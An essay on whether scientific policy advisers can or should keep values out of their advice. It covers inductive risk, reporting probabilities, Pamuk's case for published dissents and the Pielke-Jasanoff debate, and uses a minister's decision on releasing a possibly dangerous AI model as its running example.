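Philosophers call the standard these advisers would have to meet the value-free ideal. In *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, the opening chapter of her book, Heather Douglas (2009) describes it as the view that social, ethical and political values should not influence scientists' reasoning. Under this ideal, values may still determine which disease a laboratory studies and how people use the results, and may rule out experiments on people who have not consented. But they should play no part when scientists weigh the evidence and draw conclusions. Douglas rejects the ideal because she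 thinks it would be undesirable even if scientists could achieve it.

There is a good democratic reason for wanting advisers to keep facts and values apart. Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) points out that governments rely on scientific findings, so if scientists' moral views shape those findings, a handful of experts help set goals that voters and their representatives should set.

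### How much evidence is enough

The best-known argument against the ideal comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It applies even to a scientist with no biases. Rudner sets aside the familiar complaint that scientists have biases, since a defender of the ideal can agree and say that they should try harder to avoid them.

Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would demand much more evidence about the drug, because people will die if we are wrong. Statisticians face the same choice when they set a significance level. At the usual 5 percent level, when there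 is no effect, a test will still find one about one time in twenty. Mathematics can't establish that this is the right rate.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk" (Douglas 2000, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*). Jasanoff's "serviceable truth" is knowledge sound enough to support a decision, which raises the same question of how sound is enough.

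To see the problem in numbers, suppose the minister's adviser must either warn that the AI model is dangerous or give no warning. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. A false alarm causes harm *a*, perhaps because the government blocks a harmless model and new drugs arrive late. A missed danger causes harm *b*. For simplicity, assume a correct choice causes no harm.

If the adviser warns, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the alarm is false, so the expected cost is *a*(1 − *p*). If the adviser does not warn, the expected cost is *bp*. Warning is the cheaper choice when *bp* is greater than *a*(1 − *p*), which is the same as:

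*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose two advisers have read the same studies and both put the probability at 5 percent. The cautious one thinks a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 99, the threshold for warning is 1 percent. The expected loss is 0.95 from warning and 4.95 from not warning, so this adviser warns. The bolder one thinks a missed danger would be only four times as bad, which puts the threshold at 20 percent. The expected loss from warning is still 0.95, but the expected loss from not warning is only 0.20, so this adviser does not warn.

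The cautious adviser tells the minister that the model is dangerous, and the bolder one says there is no good evidence that it is. Because both seem to be describing the model, the minister may conclude that they disagree about biology, when they disagree only about which mistake would be worse. Neither adviser has deliberately hidden anything, and both may be unaware that they made a value judgement.

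### Reporting the probability instead

The obvious remedy is for both advisers to say only "5 percent". Jeffrey (1956) argued for this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, so he concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it.

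Suppose tests on a sample make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That might be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey, but not for a doctor inoculating a child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, one of them gets the wrong advice. Always applying the strictest standard would not solve this, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey.

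The minister also has more than one decision to make. A 5 percent chance of danger may be too low to justify blocking the AI model but high enough to justify making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers, since a false alarm there would lead to little more than some extra paperwork. The minister can use the 5 percent figure for both decisions, but a verdict of "dangerous" or "safe" would suit only one. The minister, who answers to voters, can then supply *a* and *b*.

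Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5 percent, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. His answer is reasonable up to a point, because being 5 percent confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence. Jeffrey still counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest against his view, and admitted that the difficulties "may be fatal". Nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and physics textbooks state their laws without attaching probabilities to them.

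Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends Rudner's conclusion for policy advisers, partly because of how they must communicate their results. Suppose a ministry's form allows only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, and an adviser's estimate falls between two of them. The adviser has to round it up or down, and it would be irresponsible to do so without thinking about which mistake would do more harm.

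### What goes into the number

Douglas has a better objection to Jeffrey. Scientists make many judgement calls before they can estimate a probability, and the minister will never hear about most of them. Her main example is a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results.

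Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists used a newly revised set of categories, still could not agree, and settled the matter by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as cancer will probably make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which leads to needlessly strict rules, while counting none of them will probably make it look safer than it is. After the 1990 count, Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

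The usual protection against bias is not to tell the pathologists which rats received the chemical. If they then lean one way on borderline slides, they will do so equally for all the rats, and the comparison between groups may still be valid. But the higher doses of dioxin had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could recognize the slides from rats given those doses, and those slides included most of the borderline cases.

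The scientists also had to decide how to interpret the counts. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats given none. Perhaps dioxin causes cancer only above a certain dose, by damaging the liver so badly that it has to regrow. Or perhaps the study was too small to show the effect. With 50 rats in each group, it could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred animals, which would matter a great deal in a country of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits for dioxin about 100 times as high as the United States and other countries that did not.

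Douglas argues that scientists who face such choices should consider what would happen if they were wrong. Values can affect how much evidence they demand, but can never count as evidence. She exempts cases in which a mistake is very unlikely or would harm nobody outside the field, and gives research on beams of atoms as an example.

Pielke thought she conceded too much. In "The Myth of Objective Scientists", his review of her book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he complained that she ended up with the conventional view that value-free science is possible in some circumstances. But the concession seems right, and Pielke needs it more than most people do, because his science arbiter has a role only if science can answer some questions without value judgments.

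An adviser who answers the minister's question with a probability based on the laboratory trial of AI help must decide whether to give more weight to the core tasks or to the intermediate steps, where AI looked more helpful. The adviser must also guess how much the models have improved since the trial. Different judgements lead to different probabilities, and the minister sees only the resulting figure.

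### Betz's defence of the ideal

Betz thinks scientists can usually avoid making these choices. They can report all the slide counts, calculate the risk both with and without a safe dose, try several significance levels, and give the minister the whole range of results. They can state an assumption openly, after an "if". Jeffrey wanted a probability for every hypothesis, but Betz thinks scientists who cannot estimate one can simply say that an effect is possible, or that they have been unable to rule it out.

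His model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, authors report only that scientists understand a process poorly. As knowledge improves, they can give the direction of a change, then its rough size, then a range, and then a likelihood. They give a full set of probabilities for the possible outcomes only at the highest level.

Douglas had already replied to this kind of proposal in a passage that Betz quotes. She argues that someone still has to decide that the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment". Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. Those claims could be wrong too, but ministers do not worry about that possibility.

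Betz is right that a scientist can nearly always find something to say that is beyond reasonable doubt, but it may not be useful. For example, the AI model could help someone start an epidemic, and it could also help someone prevent one. An adviser who mentions only the first possibility has decided that it deserves more of the minister's attention. Reporting every result does not solve this problem. Combining three slide counts, two views about a safe dose and three significance levels gives 18 estimates of the danger of dioxin, and a busy minister will remember one or two. Betz admits that scientists may lack the resources to identify and state every uncertainty. He regards value-free advice as an ideal to approach, which is more plausible than claiming that advisers can fully achieve it.

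Whether the remaining value judgements matter depends on how much they change the estimate. Suppose that different judgement calls lead one adviser to report a 4 percent chance of danger and another 6 percent. A minister whose threshold for acting is 1 percent will act on either figure, and one whose threshold is 20 percent will act on neither, so the advisers' values do not affect the decision. If the estimates instead run from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, as they might when experts estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, the decision at either threshold will depend on which adviser the minister consults. Jeffrey's remedy therefore works well only when competent people's estimates are close together.

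### Pamuk's dilemma and the swine flu decision

Most of these philosophers ask whether advice can be neutral, but the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk asks how useful neutral advice would be. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021), she counts a committee as neutral if it makes no judgements about moral and political values, and as useful if it helps the government choose its goals and reach them. She argues that a committee has to give up some neutrality to become more useful, and vice versa.

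A committee reporting on acid rain could list the chemical and biological changes in a lake without calling any of them "damage", but then most readers would not know whether to worry. It could report only the best-supported findings, but then it might leave out an unlikely disaster that a cautious minister would want to know about. If it uses the word "damage" or decides which unlikely disasters to include, it is making value judgements that nobody elected it to make, even if it recommends nothing. Making a recommendation takes it further from neutrality. Pamuk classes Pielke's pure scientist and arbiter as neutral advisers, and his honest broker and issue advocate as advisers who prefer usefulness to neutrality.

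Her main example of what can go wrong is an American decision about swine flu. In February 1976 the disease broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The country had not had an outbreak since 1918–19, and officials feared another pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, called a meeting of its advisory committee on immunisation. There was no sign of outbreaks elsewhere, and nobody knew how severe this strain was.

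The committee first recommended that the government produce a vaccine but not give it to anyone yet. The CDC's director wanted to go further, and telephoned the members to ask whether they would oppose immunising everyone in the country within three months. None did. The director's memo soon reached President Gerald Ford, who accepted the plan. By the end of the year 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to an increased risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The episode also damaged public trust in immunisation.

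The decision to vaccinate everyone may have been right even though no pandemic came, because a bad enough pandemic might justify it at even a 2 percent chance. The real failure was that Ford could not weigh the chance himself. Several members of the committee later said they had thought a pandemic unlikely, but Pamuk reports that policymakers never heard this. Stockpiling the vaccine and giving it to everyone also needed different thresholds, like the decisions of Jeffrey's doctor and vet. If the alarm is false, stockpiling wastes some money, but vaccinating 40 million people may hurt some of them. Yet if the committee had kept strictly to the evidence, it could have told Ford little more than that a pandemic was possible, and he would still have had to decide whether to order a vaccine.

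American health officials made a similar mistake about masks in early 2020. They did not know whether the coronavirus spread through fine particles in the air, or whether people without symptoms could pass it on. Overstating the benefit of masks might leave hospitals short of them, while understating it might lead more people to catch the disease. The officials chose which risk to take, then presented that choice as a fact about masks. Anthony Fauci, one of the government's leading scientists, said there was "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask". When the officials recommended masks in April, many people did not follow the advice, though President Trump's insistence that masks were voluntary made matters worse.

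### Why Pamuk turns to the public

If advisers cannot avoid value judgements, perhaps they should try to make good ones. Douglas wants them to consider the moral consequences of error and preferably use the public's values instead of their own. Pamuk replies that this works where society has already settled how to weigh lives against economic interests, as she thinks it has for air pollution. On a new technology, there may be no settled public view. Choosing varied members does not make a committee representative of the public either, because the committee is small and its members are unusually educated. Whoever chooses them also has to decide which viewpoints are relevant before the committee has worked out what the issue is.

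She concludes that a committee cannot solve the problem internally, and that its report should start a public debate. Other scientists, journalists, opposition parties and the people affected can then question the report's assumptions and raise concerns that the committee's members do not share. These critics need to know what the members disagreed about, which a consensus report leaves out. She proposes that members who disagree with the majority publish dissents explaining and defending their view, as US Supreme Court justices do. She also expects the majority to be more careful if it knows a dissent is coming.

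Her best evidence that scrutiny works comes from the CDC's immunisation committee, which the director had polled by telephone in 1976. At public meetings in 2020, the committee proposed giving scarce COVID-19 vaccines to essential workers before older people, because more of the workers came from minorities that the disease had hit hardest. More people would die overall under this plan, but the committee called the difference "minimal". Critics pointed out that, on the CDC's own data, it came to thousands of deaths. The committee then moved people over 75 up the list. People can disagree about which plan was fairer, but outsiders had noticed that "minimal", which sounded like a measurement, was a value judgement.

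Pamuk found no committee that published written dissents during the pandemic, so her main proposal remains largely untested. The danger is that politicians will pick whichever opinion suits them. She answers that this objection assumes the worst about politicians and the best about scientists, and cites research showing that people do not trust findings less when scientists report uncertainty, especially when they do so in numbers. But reading that a figure is uncertain differs from watching two experts contradict each other. Contessa (2021), in *It Takes a Village to Trust Science*, notes that non-experts struggle to decide which of two genuine experts to believe, and that most proposed solutions expect too much of ordinary citizens. Public scrutiny will therefore depend heavily on people with the time and training to read a dissent, such as journalists, legislators' staff and other scientists.

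### What the minister's adviser can do

An adviser can still make it much easier for a minister to apply the government's values instead of the adviser's own. The advice about the AI model might be, with invented numbers: "I think there is a 5 percent chance that this model would substantially help a novice with a biological weapon. I'm assuming it is more useful in a laboratory than the mid-2025 models were. If it isn't, I would say 2 percent. A colleague who gives more weight to the tests on computer problems says 12 percent."

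The adviser can then show what these figures imply for people who weigh the two mistakes differently:

| How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm | Warn if the chance is above | At 5 percent | From 2 to 12 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | Do not warn | Do not warn |
| 9 times | 10% | Do not warn | Depends on the estimate |
| 19 times | 5% | Evenly balanced | Depends on the estimate |
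| 99 times | 1% | Warn | Warn |

A minister who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad can decide without waiting for the experts to agree, and so can one who thinks it is four times as bad, because no estimate in the range would change either minister's decision. For ministers in between, the experts' disagreement matters, and another trial might be worth the money. The table also lets two ministers who disagree see whether they are arguing about the model or about how much risk to accept.

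The adviser's values have still had some influence on what counts as "substantial" help, which assumptions to vary and whose estimates to include. As Pamuk observes, scientists may not recognise their own value judgements, and an adviser cannot declare an unnoticed assumption. A colleague who does not share the assumption is more likely to spot it, which is a good reason to publish dissents alongside the figures. For example, if a report covers only biological weapons, a dissenting member could object that losing control of the model is the greater danger. The minister would not learn of that objection from a more careful range of probabilities for a biological attack.

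## Should advice widen the choice or narrow it?

The adviser's table had only two choices, to warn or not to warn. A minister usually has more than two, and an adviser influences the decision by choosing which of them to mention. Pielke wants more advisers to lay out a wide range of policies. In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, her review of his book for American Scientist, Jasanoff (2008) argues that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the range. She agrees with him that there should be more honest brokers, but thinks he has misunderstood what they should offer.

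### Questions that change sides

Pielke distinguishes disputes that facts can settle, such as whether to shelter from a tornado, from those they cannot, such as abortion. Jasanoff objects that the line between them keeps moving as knowledge grows. For example, a family's fuel use was once a matter of lifestyle, but climate science has led many people to see heavy use as undesirable or even punishable. She also says that biology has undercut the case for racial discrimination by showing that skin colour is not associated with significant differences in ability. Her last example is that reprogrammed cells might defuse the dispute over embryonic stem cells by giving researchers a substitute.

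The example of race is the weakest, because most people who oppose discrimination would oppose it whatever biologists found. Biology removed an excuse for discrimination, but people still needed the moral principle. The climate example is better, though the science changed minds partly because people already thought it wrong to harm others. Cell reprogramming works differently, because it gives both sides a new option, as the substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals did. It therefore supports Pielke's case for widening the choice, though it doesn't settle whether an embryo matters morally.

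Pielke could accept all this and tell experts to repeat his test from time to time. Jasanoff's objection is harder to answer when experts help move a dispute from one kind to the other, as she believes they did in Britain in the 1980s.

### The fourteen-day limit on embryo research

In July 1982, when British law hardly regulated in vitro fertilisation, the government set up an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee's members came from many professions. Its terms of reference covered social, ethical and legal questions as well as medicine, and required it "to make recommendations" (Hansard, 1984).

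The committee proposed allowing scientists to experiment on embryos, under state regulation, until the fourteenth day. Biologists could describe an embryo at fourteen days, but they could not show that it deserved protection from that age. The limit was a negotiated answer to a moral question, informed by biology. Jasanoff credits the committee with creating a politically acceptable boundary, and argues that this kind of consensus can take the politics out of a conflict that would otherwise paralyse a country.

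The 14-day limit was still in place more than thirty years later, when a conference held by the British charity PET debated whether to extend it, according to PET's *The Warnock report and the 14 day rule*. The consensus was incomplete, since the report included three statements of dissent, but it gave Parliament a basis for legislation, and Britain set up a regulator in 1990.

Warnock's committee is a less clear example of narrowing than Jasanoff suggests. People who thought all embryo experiments wrong and people who wanted research without such limits had no obvious compromise until the committee offered one. It added an option and then recommended it. Three years before Jasanoff's review, Sarewitz and Pielke wrote in their answer to two other critics that governments act on a contentious issue either when one side becomes able to impose its will or when somebody finds an option that both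 sides prefer to further fighting. This argument is Pielke's best answer to Jasanoff because it explains her own example.

It also matters who narrowed the choice. The government had asked this committee for a recommendation, not all of its members were scientists, and Parliament had the final say. The case supports asking such a body to propose a compromise. It gives much less support for letting a panel of embryologists, when a minister asks them for the facts, decide among themselves which policies the minister should hear about.

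### Scientists and the Kyoto Protocol

Pielke's main example of harmful narrowing is the Kyoto Protocol. He thinks climate scientists who strongly supported the treaty reduced the broad question of what to do about climate change to a choice for or against one agreement.

In *Wanted* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), he and Sarewitz had already explained what the argument over Kyoto left out. They believed that even fully implementing the treaty would have "no discernible effect" on the climate's impacts on society and the environment. They wanted governments to invest directly in cleaner energy, which would also improve health and national security, and to help people prepare for extreme weather. Neither policy required more certainty about the future climate. Yet the United States had spent more than $20 billion on climate research in thirteen years, mainly to reduce uncertainty,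 while investment in energy research had fallen by almost two-thirds since the late 1970s. They compared this to a medical research agency that tried to predict when people would die instead of helping them live longer.

Jasanoff replies that there were good political reasons to support Kyoto. A treaty is only the start of international cooperation. It keeps governments talking, and over the years they may change its terms and even the assumptions behind it. Someone who knew that Kyoto's targets were inadequate could still have preferred it to the United States leaving the negotiations.

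Pielke judges the Kyoto Protocol by its effect on the climate, and Jasanoff judges it by its effect on later negotiations, so they could both be right. Events support her argument only modestly. The United States had declined to take part years before she wrote. The talks continued and produced the Paris Agreement in 2015, but they were based on a 1992 convention, five years older than Kyoto, so it is hard to tell how much the protocol contributed to them.

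Her defence also depends on a judgement about diplomacy, in which climate scientists have no special expertise. A scientist could have said, "This treaty will hardly change the temperature, but I support it because it keeps governments at the table." Pielke has no objection to such open advocacy. But a scientist who said only that the science supported Kyoto gave the public no chance to consider the real reason.

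### Brokering scientific alternatives

Jasanoff also thinks that Pielke misreads what is wrong with the linear model. Pielke was troubled when John Holdren, an environmental scientist, said that exposing the errors in Lomborg's book "was not a political act but a scientific duty", because this implied that people must get the science right before they discuss policy. Jasanoff admires balanced committees that examine the facts carefully, and thinks Holdren may have been defending that kind of work against Lomborg's idiosyncratic reading. She points out that nearly everyone would rather have relevant knowledge before acting, and to that extent "we are all subscribers to the linear model".

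She thinks the problem starts in the research itself, where scientists build values into their priorities and methods, come to take those values for granted, and give outsiders no chance to question them. Pielke quotes her in agreeing that facts and values are entangled, but his remedy mostly begins once there are findings to connect to policies, whereas hers would begin with the choices that produced those findings. She therefore wants advisers to be "honest brokers of scientific alternatives", who are humble about what they know and open about how uncertain it is.

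The minister's adviser might do this by saying, "The laboratory trial could mean that AI barely helps a beginner, since about as many people finished the core tasks without it. It could also mean that AI helps at nearly every step, but the trial was too small to tell whether that help would lead to a finished virus. Some of my colleagues say we tested the wrong people, and they worry more about a trained biologist with a newer model." The adviser has mentioned no policies, whereas a broker of policies would summarise the evidence more briefly and spend the time on what a restricted release would do.

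An adviser who presents rival readings of the evidence stays close to what scientists know best, and the minister learns that "the science" includes a choice about whom to test. British practice tends to discourage this. Palmer, Owens and Doubleday (2018), in *Perfecting the 'elevator pitch'*, observe that official guidelines call for "robust, joined-up evidence" from chief scientific advisers, and that this reinforces the assumption that advice is most useful as a single definitive reading. They also recall that Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's wartime scientific adviser, had a reputation for supplying reasons for whatever the prime minister already wanted to do. Having to present rival readings would make it harder for an adviser to do this.

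But the minister still has to decide, and three readings of a trial do not show what a restricted release would achieve. Listing readings can also become a way to avoid giving an opinion. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that scientists should offer their judgement rather than pass the responsibility to others, and criticises those who respond to the problem of inductive risk by hedging their claims. The adviser can meet this objection by also saying which reading seems most likely and why.

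Jasanoff's proposal for a broker of scientific alternatives is consistent with her praise for Warnock if the two describe different jobs. Scientific advisers would show where the evidence is open to dispute, without narrowing the policies, and a body with a mandate to settle a moral conflict would propose the compromise.

### Who writes the list

No adviser can list every option. If a minister could impose or drop each of five conditions on a release, there would be 32 combinations, even before considering dates or countries. Somebody has to reduce these to a handful. Rice (2021), in *Some reflections on (corona) truth wars*, quotes the political theorist Mark Brown, who wrote that "every definition of policy options involves the exercise of power". He included the definitions that Pielke's honest brokers would offer. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) quotes E. E. Schattschneider's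 older version of this warning, that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Pielke named the view of democracy behind the honest broker after Schattschneider.

Advisers usually say they leave out options that are not feasible, but "not feasible" can mean several things. An option may be physically impossible, which a scientist can judge. It may be illegal, in which case a minister might change the law. Or it may be unpopular, which ministers know more about than their advisers do. Pielke suggests asking which policies are consistent with the scientific results. That would exclude a safeguard that fails every test, but ruling out one of the five conditions would still leave 16 combinations.

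The people who write the list of options may also have a stake in which one is chosen. In 2004 a National Research Council panel recommended using the space shuttle to extend the life of the Hubble telescope, and Pielke points out that many of its members had a professional interest in keeping Hubble going. He wanted the panel to offer a range of options instead. That would have been better, but the same members could have written a list in which the shuttle mission was the only attractive option.

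Pielke has since conceded some of this. Two otherwise admiring reviewers, Kevin Curry and Susan Clark, complained that he had not developed the broker's role fully, shown how bodies such as the Office of Technology Assessment had improved decisions, or explained how committees of brokers would fit into existing institutions. In *Review of The Honest Broker in Policy Sciences* (Pielke 2009), he called this criticism "well taken". In a later newsletter, he defines the broker as someone who wants to "clarify, or sometimes to expand" the options. On that definition, a broker could do the job well without adding any options.

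### Mapping whole pathways

Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch, who work at a climate research institute in Berlin, describe in more detail what a panel of brokers should do. They compare the panel to mapmakers and the politicians to navigators. The map shows several policy pathways, each with a goal, the means of reaching it and the consequences of those means, including side effects on other things people care about.

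They take from the American philosopher John Dewey the idea that people cannot judge a goal properly until they know what reaching it would involve. Suppose a government wants to keep global warming below 2 degrees as cheaply as possible, and taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy. The cheapest plan may rely heavily on fuel from crops. Growing the crops could drive up food prices, and clearing land for them could release more greenhouse gases. The government then has to add food security to its goals, and may even want to reconsider the 2-degree target. Pielke's restaurant guide takes the visitor's tastes as given, but this kind of map might lead people to change what they want.

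A panel would work in stages. Researchers and the people affected by a problem define it together, including any rival definitions. They then explore possible policies and their consequences, and publish several pathways, stating the main assumptions, value judgements and uncertainties. The public debates the pathways, politicians decide, and researchers later check what the chosen policy did. Scientists may agree on how sound the analysis of each pathway is, but they do not negotiate a consensus on which one to take.

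The IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions compared the implications of more and less ambitious targets without recommending one. This partly addresses Pielke's earlier complaint that the panel did not assess policy alternatives.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that the work is slow and laborious, and that researchers know little about the effects of existing policies. They also accept that some officials do not want their preferred policy challenged, and that governments may resist evaluation of their past actions. A panel can map only a few pathways, so its choice may be biased. To counter this, Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve policymakers and other interested people in the choice, and make sure that the pathways reflect opposing political views. This should help, but involving policymakers could also let a government exclude an embarrassing option.

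A further objection is that the mapmakers' values still shape the map. *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a Dutch thesis, describes the model as an attempt to avoid the problem of inductive risk by leaving the final choice to policymakers. But policymakers choose between pathways whose costs and dangers the panel has estimated, and those estimates depend on judgements about how much evidence is enough. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would reply that no account of the facts is free of values, and that the panel should declare the judgements that matter.

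### One menu for the minister

A small map for the minister's decision about the AI model might look like this:

| Option | What it offers | Side effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Everyone gets the medical benefits at once | Attackers get the model too | The developer's existing safeguards |
| **Staged release**, to vetted laboratories first | Most of the research benefit | Small and poorer laboratories wait | Good vetting, and no leaks |
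| **Release with conditions**, such as stronger safeguards | Wide access with less danger | Safeguards may block legitimate biology | Safeguards that determined people cannot get round |
| **Delay** of six months for a new trial | Better evidence | Patients wait, and a rival may release first | A trial that could change the decision |
| **Refusal** | No added danger from this model | The benefits are lost | Rivals not releasing something similar |

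The invented figures from the previous section can show what the minister gains from an extra option. Suppose again that there is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and that refusing a harmless model costs 1 unit. Now add a staged release, which costs only 0.3 units if the model is harmless and prevents four-fifths of the harm if it is dangerous. The expected losses are:

| How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm | Release | Staged release | Refusal |
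|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | **0.20** | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 9 times | 0.45 | **0.38** | 0.95 |
| 19 times | 0.95 | **0.48** | 0.95 |
| 99 times | 4.95 | 1.28 | **0.95** |

If the only options are release and refusal, a minister in the third row has no reason to prefer either. The staged release halves the expected loss. It is also the best choice for anyone who thinks a missed danger is between about 7 and 66 times as bad as a false alarm, so people with quite different values could agree on it. The fourteen-day limit worked in much the same way. For ministers with more extreme views, the new option adds reading but no benefit.

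The new option can also do harm. If vetting is lax and the staged release prevents only one-fifth of the harm, the expected loss in the third row rises to about 1.05, worse than either release or refusal. A minister under pressure from both sides may still choose it because it looks like a compromise. An adviser who adds an option, as a broker does, therefore also has to say how well it is likely to work.

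Removing an option saves the minister's time and can prevent a mistake. If testers repeatedly get around every safeguard the developer proposes, the adviser has a good reason to remove release with conditions from the list, and can show the minister the tests. Removing refusal because a rival will soon release a similar model is harder to justify, since that is a forecast and a minister who heard it might decide to call the rival's government. The adviser should leave refusal on the list and put the forecast beside it.

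Someone who shares Jasanoff's admiration for Warnock might want to rule out most options in advance. A committee with a mandate and a varied membership could agree that any model which raises a beginner's success by more than a certain amount may go only to vetted laboratories. Developers would know the rule before they built anything, and ministers would not have to repeat the argument for every model. But the rule would fix one attitude to risk and one way of measuring help, and AI models change much faster than the embryos Warnock's rule covered. The committee would need to review its limit every few months and publish the options it had rejected and its reasons, so that a later minister could bring one back.

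## Does advocacy cost an adviser credibility?

A minister has to believe what an adviser says about the evidence, whether the adviser offers five options or recommends one. Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear people would stop believing them. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear of losing it with other scientists. Researchers have mostly tested the effect on the public, usually by describing a fictional scientist to a large sample of people and asking how much they trust the scientist.

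### Recommending a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a climate scientist called Dr Dave Wilson and one of six Facebook posts by him. One post reported a recent finding, another described the risks of climate change, and another gave the pros and cons of several policies. The other three called for action in general, for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-burning power stations, or for more nuclear power stations. One of the team described the experiment in The Conversation (*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*), and the publisher's summary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), describes the six posts.

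Only the call for nuclear power made Wilson less credible. This may be because nuclear power was more controversial. That seems likelier than the explanation suggested in the publisher's summary, that people object when a scientist endorses a specific policy, since limiting emissions from coal is also a specific policy and endorsing it did Wilson no harm. Some readers may also have doubted that a climate scientist knew much about reactors. Simon Donner, the climate scientist who defends his colleagues' rights as citizens, welcomed the results but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say whatever they liked.

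The review of earlier research in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newspaper opinion articles affect credibility in much the same way. In one experiment, climate scientists who suggested education campaigns were seen as more credible than those who only gave information, but the advantage disappeared when they recommended regulation instead.

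*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Pielke's roles in a Dutch experiment. In January 2025, 996 people were given an article about replacing garden tiles with plants, supposedly by a professor of ecology and climate. In one version the professor was a science arbiter, who explained how greenery cools a city. In the other he was an issue advocate, who said he had removed all the tiles from his own garden, told readers to do the same, and wanted the government to encourage it, perhaps with financial aid.

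Readers found the advocate slightly more credible than the arbiter, though the researchers had expected no difference. The average scores all lay between 5.1 and 5.3 out of seven, so the gap was about a fifth of a point at most. Readers thought the advocate more sensitive, and about equally expert, competent and trustworthy. He did not make them more likely to feel that they should do something about their own gardens.

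Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, so this was an easy test for an advocate. Fewer than 40 percent of his readers agreed that his personal views had shaped what he wrote. His version was also more personal, and readers may have responded well to the story about his garden rather than to his advocacy. Opinion still divided slightly, as readers who worried about climate change found the advocate more credible than the arbiter, while those who worried least found him less credible.

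This kind of division is a bigger problem for a government adviser than for a newspaper columnist. If half the members of a parliament trust an adviser one point more after a speech and the other half one point less, average trust has not changed, but the adviser can no longer settle a factual dispute between the two halves.

Credibility also has several parts, and advocacy may affect them differently. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and others, who found that advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. People also thought the advocate cared more about society's interests. A campaigner might gladly accept that combination, but a science arbiter needs to seem objective.

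### Claiming that science proves the policy

How a scientist recommends a policy can matter as much as which policy it is. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024) tested this in three German disputes, over closing schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, banning domestic flights because of climate change, and shooting wolves in residential areas. It compared an "honest broker", a label borrowed from Pielke, with an "epistocrat", its term for an expert who claims that science proves a policy, which leaves the public nothing to debate.

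About 2,000 people took part in the experiment on each dispute. They gave their own views on the policy, then read one of four versions of a short news report. In the schools dispute, the report quoted a fictional Professor Justus Schmidt, either an epidemiologist in favour of closing schools or a child psychiatrist in favour of opening them. In the epistocrat version, the psychiatrist said that his findings made closures "no longer justifiable" and that politicians must "listen to the science". In the honest broker version, he reported the same findings and saw good reasons to keep schools open, but he acknowledged that people were still getting infected and said that society should openly discuss how to weigh these problems against each other.

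The participants then rated Schmidt and his evidence on seven-point scales. Their existing opinions had a large effect. For each extra point of support for pandemic restrictions, people trusted the epidemiologist who wanted to close schools about half a point more. The style of the advice mattered less. In the disputes over flights and wolves, people trusted the broker about 0.4 points more than the epistocrat on average. In the schools dispute, the average difference was about 0.15 points for the epidemiologist, which could have been due to chance, and close to zero for the psychiatrist.

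The gains were larger among people who opposed the recommendation. The table shows how much more these people trusted the broker than the epistocrat, in standardised effect sizes. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| What the scientist recommended | Opponents' extra trust in the scientist | Opponents' extra trust in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continue domestic flights | 0.76 | 0.58 |
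| Ban domestic flights | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Shoot wolves in residential areas | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Protect wolves | 0.51 | 0.48 |
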